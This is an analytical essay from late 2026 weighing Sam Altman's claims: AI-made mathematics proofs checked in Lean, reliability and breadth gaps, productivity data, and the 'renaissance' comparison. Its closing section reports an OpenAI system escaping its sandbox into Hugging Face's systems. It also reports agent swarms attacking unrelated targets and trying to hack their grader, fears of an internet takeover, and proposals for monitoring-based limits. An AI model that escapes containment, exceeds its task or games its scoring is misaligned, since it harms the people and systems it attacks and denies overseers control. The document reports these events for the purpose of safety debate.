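Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a theorem as an exact statement and then spells out every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step, including tedious ones that a human referee might skip, and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Mistakes can still get in if the kernel has a bug, if the user has added an extra axiom, or if the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means.

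#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in a finite time, forming what mathematicians call a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 agents did the work, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI.

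*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the work took about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous work. The result therefore came from many agents working as a research community does, but in about four days.

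The proof also led to a dispute over whether OpenAI's model had drawn on other mathematicians' work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions. He says OpenAI didn't answer that, but told him the model did not look up user data. If the model had seen their drafts, its achievement would be much smaller. In November the pair announced a stronger result on the same problem.

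OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. An untrained model can't learn to solve a Millennium problem in a week, so this was presumably further training of an existing one. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI may since have started selling some of this ability, if gw is right about the model's link to GPT-6.2 Astra.

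#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that they fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%, counting some results that made progress on a problem without fully solving it.

Nine per cent sounds low until one looks at the effort involved. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A very good mathematician who spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems, most of them outside their own speciality, would be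 lucky to solve a handful. (An open problem isn't always a hard one, though. Some stay open because hardly anyone has tried them.)

The quality of the papers is less certain than their quantity. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of them came with checkable proof code, which leaves roughly 400 that people have to check by reading. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026), and others probably contain mistakes too. Mathematicians advising the company described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

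#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula can estimate how many primes there are below a given number. There are 78,498 below one million, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. Under the hypothesis, that error can't exceed about 550, and the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the given number.

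Bernhard Riemann connected these errors to the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to nearly all complex numbers *s*. He hypothesized that every *s* where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, except for the negative even numbers.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, releasing 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he said the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to read, so a computer had to check it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

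A day after the announcement, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof after addressing each way it could have gone wrong. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof.

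The theorem is true, but mathematicians can't yet say much about why. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains the new ideas people had hoped for.

The proof is also a joint achievement. By Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is good evidence that a first-rate mathematician working with Claude can do what mathematicians alone had failed to do for 167 years, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do by itself.

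Even "failed to do" may turn out to be wrong. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it in late November. If the proof holds up, one person will have reached the same result, and the most famous AI result of the year will no longer be an example of something beyond the best human.

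#### Invariant subspaces

The next result is better evidence of what AI can do on its own. Anthropic credited it to an internal Claude model, with its researchers reading and confirming the argument and improving the presentation.

When a globe spins, every point on it moves except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a flat part of the space that the motion never takes a point out of. In any complex space with a finite number of dimensions (two or more), every linear operator, a kind of rule for moving points, has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether this is still true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting used in quantum mechanics, if the operator stretches things by a limited amount and the subspace includes its own limit points. Claude constructed an operator that has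 only the trivial ones.

The paper is five pages long. The audit site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean code from scratch, and all three checkers it used accepted the proof, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert space. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found similar operators in the 1980s, but only in the broader family called Banach spaces, which left the harder Hilbert space question open.

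In 2023 Enflo posted a preprint that reached the opposite conclusion, that every such operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. If Claude's proof is right, the preprint is wrong. Enflo may well be the world's best-known expert on this problem, so here an AI model did better than the best expert in the field. Altman's superlative calls for that comparison, but this is only one problem in one field.

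#### The four-dimensional sphere

To a topologist, a football and a rugby ball are the same, because one can be stretched into the other. Smooth topology also forbids corners and creases along the way. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space that can be stretched into the four-dimensional sphere can also be stretched into it smoothly. Mathematicians had settled the stretching version in every dimension by 2003, and the smooth four-dimensional version was the famous question that remained.

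OpenAI's six papers, dated 4 December, disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere only under stretching. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) puts their total length at about 465 pages. One proof uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped define as a research mathematician. The other uses objects called monopoles, and is the one the Lean proof covers. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, and joked that without a Lean version the lasagna proof might be "nonsense".

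The main result is therefore proved, but the Lean proof does not cover everything in the papers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that it leaves out, for example, their argument that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres. A public build had accepted the main theorem, but Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) had not yet rerun that build when the audit opened on 5 December.

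Morrison's involvement is also a reminder that the model in this case followed a research programme that people had set up, using tools that people had invented. Most human mathematicians work that way too, so this doesn't make the result less impressive, but the model did not produce a new branch of mathematics from nothing.

#### Cryptography and physics

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record (2026). In an interview translated in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman said he knew of no immediate crisis but expected mathematically strong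 models to find serious holes in existing systems.

This may be the most consequential discovery of the autumn, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Cryptographers have tried to break these systems for decades, and success would have made any of them famous, so finding a real weakness would be strong evidence that the models can outdo a whole research field. But a "weakness" could be anything from a complete break to a slight improvement on an attack that remains impractical. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

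The physics results are easier to judge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Graders first marked several of the answers wrong, then found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, unlike the models that produced most of the mathematics results. The problems were well defined, though, and much of a physicist's skill is in finding questions worth a day's calculation.

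Claude had passed a longer test in September. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who now writes about physics, had challenged AI companies to compute a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory called N=4 super-Yang–Mills. An amplitude gives the chances of the possible outcomes when particles collide. Physicists calculate it as a series of corrections, called loops, each much harder to compute than the last. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, von Hippel (2026) explains that a big computation seemed a more solid test than asking for a new idea, because nobody can say in advance how hard a new idea is to find. Claude met the challenge within about a month.

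#### How close this comes to the prediction

In mathematics, Altman's prediction has nearly come true. No living mathematician has made progress on 372 open problems in a few weeks. Since the start of December, internal models have also settled two questions that specialists had worked on for decades. The next models will very likely be better at finding proofs than any individual, and the unreleased ones may be already.

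The comparison with the whole community of mathematicians is closer. The community chose the problems, built the theories and wrote Mathlib, and it will have to work out what those 17 million lines mean. It is probably losing at the narrow job of settling questions that have already been stated, but the autumn's results are not much of a test of choosing questions and inventing theories.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two of the four most famous results, so it is unclear which company will have the strongest AI mathematician in 2027.

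None of these fields requires a laboratory, either. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so models that can solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Breadth

Language models already know something about almost every subject people write about, which no person can manage. Breadth in the stronger sense means excelling at everything intelligent creatures do, and the models still have strange gaps in their abilities.

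One of them is sight. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They traced 73% of the wrong answers to models misreading what was in a picture. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text, which makes sense because a model that has misread a picture is reasoning from the wrong facts.

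Physical skill is another. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

A program trained mainly to predict text can move a body, which is remarkable. But Altman's claim was about the smartest thing known, so the models have to be compared with brains, which are extremely good at getting around a room. People rarely call this skill intelligence because nearly everyone has it. If motor skill is left out, the models' abilities look much broader.

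Models already covered more subjects than any one person before Altman made his claims, so they had breadth in that sense. The next models will probably fall short if breadth means matching the best person at everything, including seeing and moving. Altman himself expects robots to have their ChatGPT moment only in 2028 or 2029.

### Reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* is also a good test of reliability, because a clever person would be embarrassed to get the questions wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

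Independent mistakes would produce a drop of about that size. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would have about an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. In practice, though, mistakes aren't independent, since a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again.

The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model can perform but not how badly. OpenAI's mathematics results this autumn are an extreme example. The company could give its model 4,000 problems, publish progress on 372 and ignore the rest, because a correct proof is valuable however many attempts failed before it, but an airline can't ignore failed bookings in the same way.

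One reason not to make too much of the 86% is that Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it contains far more traps than everyday use does. People also make silly mistakes, especially after hundreds of easy questions. But they usually do so because they are tired or bored, and they can often correct themselves when asked to look again, while a model can miss the same obvious thing repeatedly.

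On reliability, the prediction hasn't come true. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October. The next models will probably make fewer mistakes, as new ones usually do, but nothing published by early December suggests that they are about to become more reliable than a careful expert.

### Learning something new

Most tests measure what a model can do after training. They say little about how much experience it needed to get there, and by that standard people are still extraordinary. A thirteen-year-old has usually heard fewer than 100 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. (This is a bit unfair to the models. Evolution gave the child a brain that was already good at picking up language, and the child doesn't know organic chemistry.)

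Within a single conversation, models learn much faster. A model given the manual for a programming language invented last week will start writing programs in it before a person could have finished the first chapter. But it doesn't keep the skill, because the conversation doesn't change the model's internal numbers. It has to start again next time unless some software has saved its notes. Altman said in July that this was one of the two gaps between the current models and AGI.

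The mathematical results don't settle the question. Claude's operator and the exotic spheres were new to everyone, but the models had presumably already been trained on a large part of the world's published mathematics, and mathematics has an enormous supply of solved examples. The models may be very good at combining material from their training but still slow to learn anything really unfamiliar.

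A better test would use something that didn't exist when training ended, such as a board game with unusual rules or the working habits of a particular factory. Researchers could count the hours or examples a model and a person each need to get good at it, and test both again a month later. Altman's claim is untested in this sense, and it will be difficult to defend if the next models still can't keep learning while in use, as a new employee can.

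### Altman's description of the next generation

Altman said more about what he expects from the next generation of models on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, released on 6 December. In 凤凰网's translation, he said a defining feature would be that people could combine the models with huge amounts of computing power and a feedback loop of data to invent things that were previously impossible to invent. His examples included a great new video game, a new chip, space elevators and tiny robots. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also mentioned a cure for the common cold.

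This is much easier to test than "smartest". It also changes what the prediction is about, since the inventor would be a model with a data centre and some way of trying things out, not just the program that answers questions in ChatGPT. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests how such a system could work.

In a feedback loop, the system proposes something, a test shows how well it works, and the result informs the next proposal. The length of the test limits how often the loop can run. If the test takes half an hour, the loop can run 17,520 times in a year. If it takes three months, because a factory has to make a batch of chips or mice have to grow up, the loop can run only four times. A company can run many tests side by side, but each round must wait for the one before it.

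In mathematics and software, a program can test the work, so testing and correcting it is fast. Testing a video game is nearly as quick, except that a person has to judge whether it is fun. Engineers can simulate a chip before they make it. A space elevator needs a cable at least 36,000 kilometres long, made of a material that nobody can yet produce at close to that length. The common cold comes from well over a hundred different viruses, and researchers running a trial have to wait for people to catch it or infect them on purpose.

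Altman was unsure how much physical experiments would slow progress, and he thought the order of inventions might be very hard to predict. It seems a bit easier to predict than that, because inventions that a computer can test should mostly come before those that need a factory or a clinic, and the autumn's discoveries fit this pattern.

However, "impossible to invent before" is a demanding standard. People already design good games and chips, so a better one in 2027 would show that AI is useful, but not that it had done something people couldn't. To meet the standard, the models would have to invent something that experts had tried hard to invent and failed, as with the invariant subspace problem. The next models could plausibly do this in software or chip design by the end of 2027. They are very unlikely to produce a space elevator or a cure for the cold by then, even if they are as clever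 as Altman expects.

He also talked on the podcast about what happens "as the models get much smarter than people", which suggests that the change is still under way. The lower loss of OpenAI's unreleased base model is a reason to expect it to continue. Based on the evidence from the autumn, the next models will probably be the best theorem-provers in the world but may still misread a photograph that a child would understand.

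## Whether AI has begun a "new renaissance" in work and science

Altman's claim of a "new renaissance" is about people as well as models. In Las Vegas he described people finishing years of work in a very short time and finding new ways to create value. By late 2026, programmers and scientists were starting far more work with AI's help, but the amount they finished had grown much less.

### What Altman means by the word

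The Renaissance was the period, roughly from the fourteenth century to the sixteenth, when European scholars revived Greek and Roman learning and artists and inventors built on it. (Historians popularised the name only in the nineteenth century, so Altman is early.)

Altman had used the comparison before. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could resemble "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery", but that it could also bring the turmoil of another industrial revolution, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). The best version of AI, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), would give people more agency rather than make them cogs in a machine. Ten weeks later, in Las Vegas, he said AI was already fuelling a renaissance.

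He explained what he meant by "renaissance" more fully in the a16z interview of 6 December. In 凤凰网's translation, he described the Renaissance as a time of great scientific progress, when people combined old and new ideas in new ways and many fields opened up at once. He also cared about how it felt to live then, saying that people came away with a larger sense of what they could do, whereas many who lived through the Industrial Revolution were glad of the material gains but found factory shifts and mindless work less human. A more heavily edited translation adds the condition "if all goes well", which would bring his claim closer to what he said in the UN speech, but 凤凰网's version does not include it.

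One of his two hosts thought the Industrial Revolution was about the best comparison available. The translations don't name the speaker, but he talked about retraining at his age, so he was probably Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z and the older of the pair. He said the political arguments of that time were almost identical to today's, and that people forget how hard life was before it. Average life expectancy was about 35, and when the first wife of the banker J. P. Morgan fell gravely ill, her doctor prescribed dark beer. (She died in 1862, when Britain had been industrialising for the best part of a century, so the story is more about medicine than factories.)

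The two men agreed more than their comparisons suggest. The host thought the Industrial Revolution had turned people into specialists and that AI would turn everyone into a Renaissance generalist. He worried about the transition, which for someone his age might feel like leaving the farm for a job at Ford. Altman replied that AI is unusually easy to pick up, since a child or an 85-year-old can open ChatGPT's voice mode and soon do something impressive. That is true, but a displaced worker needs to do something other people will pay for, which is much harder.

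Horowitz doesn't fully accept the industrial comparison either. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, he objected to dividing an AI-age society into workers and owners of capital, because people with initiative could set up "an army of AI agents" and go into business themselves.

### Years of work in days

The best evidence for Altman's claim about speed comes from large software rewrites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes one such project. Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, and Claude moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines, so Claude averaged nearly 49,000 a day.

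GitHub, which stores code for millions of programmers, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), this took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the rewrite was three to seven times as fast and needed fewer people.

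Both companies had something to advertise, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. But the rewritten programs exist, and even if the estimate for GitHub is double the true figure, the saving is still large.

Rewriting also suits AI unusually well because, unlike a new product, a rewrite has an original that shows almost everything it should do. An agent can give both programs the same input, compare the results and keep changing the new one until they match.

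The number of years saved can also overstate the gain. Companies used to avoid rewrites on this scale because they cost too much. If GitHub would never have paid a team to spend two years on this one, the rewrite was worth less to GitHub than two years of the team's wages. AI made the project worthwhile, which is a real benefit, but a smaller one than the headline comparison implies.

### Small startups

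Altman's own evidence is mostly about new companies. In the a16z interview, he pointed to startups with two or three founders and a gigantic fleet of agents. Sanders reports that he said such startups were impossible at that scale a year earlier. He has also noticed startups taking on problems that depend on scientific advances, which they would previously have avoided. In August he had gone further, predicting the biggest boom in small businesses in human history, according to 虎嗅网's summary of his interview with David Senra.

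There is little data on this. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, reported in its *Solo Founders Report* (2025) that the share of new startups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. That fits Altman's description, but much of the period came before agents could write whole applications, so AI can't explain all of the rise. The figures also don't measure what these founders achieved.

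A startup would show the effect first because it has no twenty-year-old billing system to connect to and no compliance department to persuade, so it can sell its product as soon as the code works. A large insurer has to do both, and they take as long as before. Altman hears a lot from OpenAI's most enthusiastic customers and is probably describing them accurately, but their experience is a poor guide to everyone else's. He admitted in August that established businesses had adapted more slowly than he expected.

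### More code, but not many more programs

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The number per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

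This is encouraging, because the obvious fear was that AI would fill the company's software with bugs. But if the share of reversed changes stays the same while the total doubles, the company has twice as many bad changes to find and undo. Pull requests are also a weak measure of useful work, because a developer ordered to double output can split one large change into two smaller ones. Counting reversals also misses changes that work but that nobody needed.

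Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the extra code reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

A company can get this result without anybody wasting time. Suppose its programmers write ten features a week and its reviewers have time to check 13. The company releases ten. AI then lets the programmers write 28 a week, but the reviewers can still only check 13. Releases go up by 30%, coding goes up by 180%, and 15 features a week pile up in front of the reviewers. (The numbers are made up to match the study, which doesn't show that review was the cause.) In general,

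finished output per week = the capacity of the slowest stage

After ten weeks, 150 features are waiting for review, and a new one will wait more than 11 weeks. The programmers are right to feel much more productive, even though their customers have seen little change. A better coding agent would not help the company now, but a better way of reviewing code would help a great deal.

Even if AI also sped up reviewing and companies released far more programs, downloads would still be limited by the time people have to try them. A new program often takes its users from an old one. If the new one is better, the gain is only the difference in value between the two.

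### Scientists with too many ideas

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. The time saved is the scientists' own estimate, and programmers have been badly wrong in similar estimates before.

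About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For example, a biologist can now come up with promising experiments much faster, but the cells still divide at the same speed.

A growing backlog can be a good sign if the new ideas are better than the old ones, because scientists can test the best of them and make better use of their laboratory time. If the new ideas merely sound plausible, a longer list doesn't help, since somebody has to sort through it. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. The quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank may be the most worth following, because AI seems to be helping them get through the testing as well, although some may have had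 fewer ideas.

In medicine, the later stages can take a long time. In September, according to Sanders, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug it had created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. The trial is expected to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. However quickly AI found the molecule, doctors have to wait for the trial results to learn whether it helps patients breathe.

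Mathematics is a misleading guide to how AI will affect other sciences because it needs no trials. Altman said startups were optimistic about applying the same methods to most fields of science. They may be right that these methods can generate ideas, but finding out which ideas work may take longer than they expect.

### The American economy

National productivity figures cover every stage of work, from the first idea to the final sale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1940s, and by nearly 3% a year during the internet boom around 2000. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would double in about 33 years.

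That number is ordinary, but AI wasn't likely to have produced a much better one yet. According to the figure in Todd's scoring, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it halved the time those tasks took, total working hours would fall by just under 3%, spread over several years as people adopted the tools. An extra 1% a year is hard to distinguish from other changes in productivity.

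Data centre construction is easier to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that it had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small for such a huge investment because most of the money goes on imports. It also comes from making AI rather than using it, so GDP would have risen even if AI had not yet made anyone more productive. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

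Altman thinks GDP is the wrong measure of AI's benefits. He told his a16z hosts that AI is "massively deflationary", so GDP may fall while people's quality of life goes up a lot. Fortune reported that he had made a similar prediction in March and warned that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". Falling prices could have this effect. If someone stops paying a lawyer $300 for a letter and gets an equally good one from a $20 subscription, spending falls by $280 and the person is no worse off.

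But statisticians already correct GDP for price changes. If AI makes legal letters cheap and people get more of them, real GDP should go up. The correction fails when something becomes free, or changes so much that its old price is no longer a useful comparison, so Altman is partly right. His version of the argument is also hard to test, because both a rise and a fall in GDP would fit it.

Pay is more worrying for Altman's comparison, because a renaissance in which most people feel more capable is hard to square with employees as a group getting a record low share of income. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It would be premature to blame AI for all of the decline, since the share has been falling for decades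 and many things affect it.

### Which piece of history fits

Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, argues that Altman has the comparison backwards. Koopman runs the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and thinks the Renaissance did very little for ordinary people. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475. Around 1800, one English child in three died before age five, compared with about one in 200 today. Koopman credits the Industrial Revolution with starting that improvement.

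The wage comparison is a bit unfair because employers in 1475 had to pay unusually well. Plague had killed so many people in the previous century that workers were scarce. But Koopman is right that nobody should choose the Renaissance for its living standards. Leonardo da Vinci left many ideas untested, and Koopman points out that two bicycle mechanics built a flying machine 400 years after Leonardo drew his at a prince's court.

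Altman has a better case about what it was like to live through industrialisation. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. So Koopman is right about the whole period, but someone who started work in 1780 would have died before most of the benefit arrived. The falling share of American income that goes to employees looks more like Allen's first period than like Renaissance Florence.

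The closest historical parallel to AI may be the printing press, which spread during the Renaissance and, like AI, made it much cheaper to produce and copy knowledge. Economists had looked for its effect in estimates of aggregate productivity and income per person, and had found none. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar compared cities instead, and found that the populations of European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than those of similar cities without one. If a city without a press grew by 30%, for example, a similar city with one would have grown by about 48%.

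Dittmar checked whether printers had chosen cities that were about to boom anyway, and found that the cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand. He also compared cities by their distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg worked and printing began. Few people elsewhere knew how to cast the metal type, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier. If distance from Mainz affected a city's later growth only through printing, this comparison separates the effect of the press from the printers' choice of location. It also pointed to a large effect.

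Some of those cities may have grown by attracting people from places without a press, so the gain to Europe as a whole could have been smaller. But Dittmar's result is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because national productivity looks ordinary. A technology can transform the places that adopt it early without noticeably changing the average. The result supports Altman less on timing, because the growth Dittmar measured came 50 to 150 years after Gutenberg's invention, and Altman was talking about next year.

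### What 2027 would have to show

Altman didn't specify what figures would count as a renaissance, so the thresholds below are a matter of judgment. They are high enough that ordinary progress wouldn't meet them.

| Measure | 2026 | What would support Altman in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on software releases | Up 30%, with coding activity up by as much as 180% | Releases at least doubled, with downloads rising as well |
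| Scientists' untested hypotheses | Backlog growing for 41%, shrinking for 25% | Shrinking for more scientists than growing, with no drop in new ideas |
| US output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year | Up by more than 3% over the whole year |
| Employees' share of US income | 49.6% | No further fall, with pay rising faster than prices |

Productivity is the least likely of these to change so soon, and one good year could just be luck. A comparison like Dittmar's would be more informative. Researchers could take pairs of similar companies, one that gave its staff agents in early 2026 and one that waited, and see which had more customers and better products at the end of 2027. Like Dittmar with his cities, they would have to check that the early adopters weren't already doing better. For startups, the useful figure is how many companies with two or three founders still have paying customers after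 a year, since agents make it easy to start a company but don't do much to stop it failing.

Altman's definition also requires many fields to open up at once. In 2026 that happened mainly in mathematics and software. A few results in biology or materials science would be better evidence of a renaissance than several hundred more theorems, if experts had tried and failed to get those results and other laboratories reproduced them.

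## Altman's call for limits on AI, September to December 2026

Altman left the risks out of his answer in Las Vegas, but he had been talking about them for three months. In September he mainly promised that OpenAI would hold back any model it could not show to be safe. By December he wanted every leading company to accept a common limit on how much smarter than people its models could become.

### September

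An accident that became public in July had changed the discussion. An OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was testing it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

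Amodei's other worry was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had been speeding up the whole industry since the summer. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, but not to stop training. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Now he believed even an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

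He published the essay on 12 September, and Altman agreed with it within hours, according to Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026). Three days later, Altman gave his own position in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He called the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and said the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it will do what they intend. OpenAI had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Altman also wanted common standards for AI companies and cooperation on safety between the United States and China.

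Engineers make safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors too, but a regulator usually decides whether they are good enough. If OpenAI both writes and judges its own safety cases, the public has to trust a company that loses money whenever it rejects one. Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast the company moved.

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. In early November he argued that human control had to constrain progress on superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). On 18 November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Greg Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should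 Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### Pachocki's limit

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data on 22 November, he proposed that the leading developers agree on levels of perplexity, which they could measure, and not cross them until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Companies would wait at the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

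Suppose OpenAI expects new abilities to start appearing at a loss of 0.70 (an illustrative number), and the companies set the first limit there. A company can track a model's loss during training, so it could stop at 0.71. Tests of ability are less convenient because most need a model that has been through post-training. Pachocki also argues that benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game.

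The other half of the proposal, the condition for starting again, is much vaguer. Nobody has a numerical measure of how well people understand a model, so the companies could agree on exactly where to stop and still argue for months about whether they were allowed to resume.

Altman backed the plan the same day. In a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, he called the data "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and said he hoped companies would agree on "common limits".

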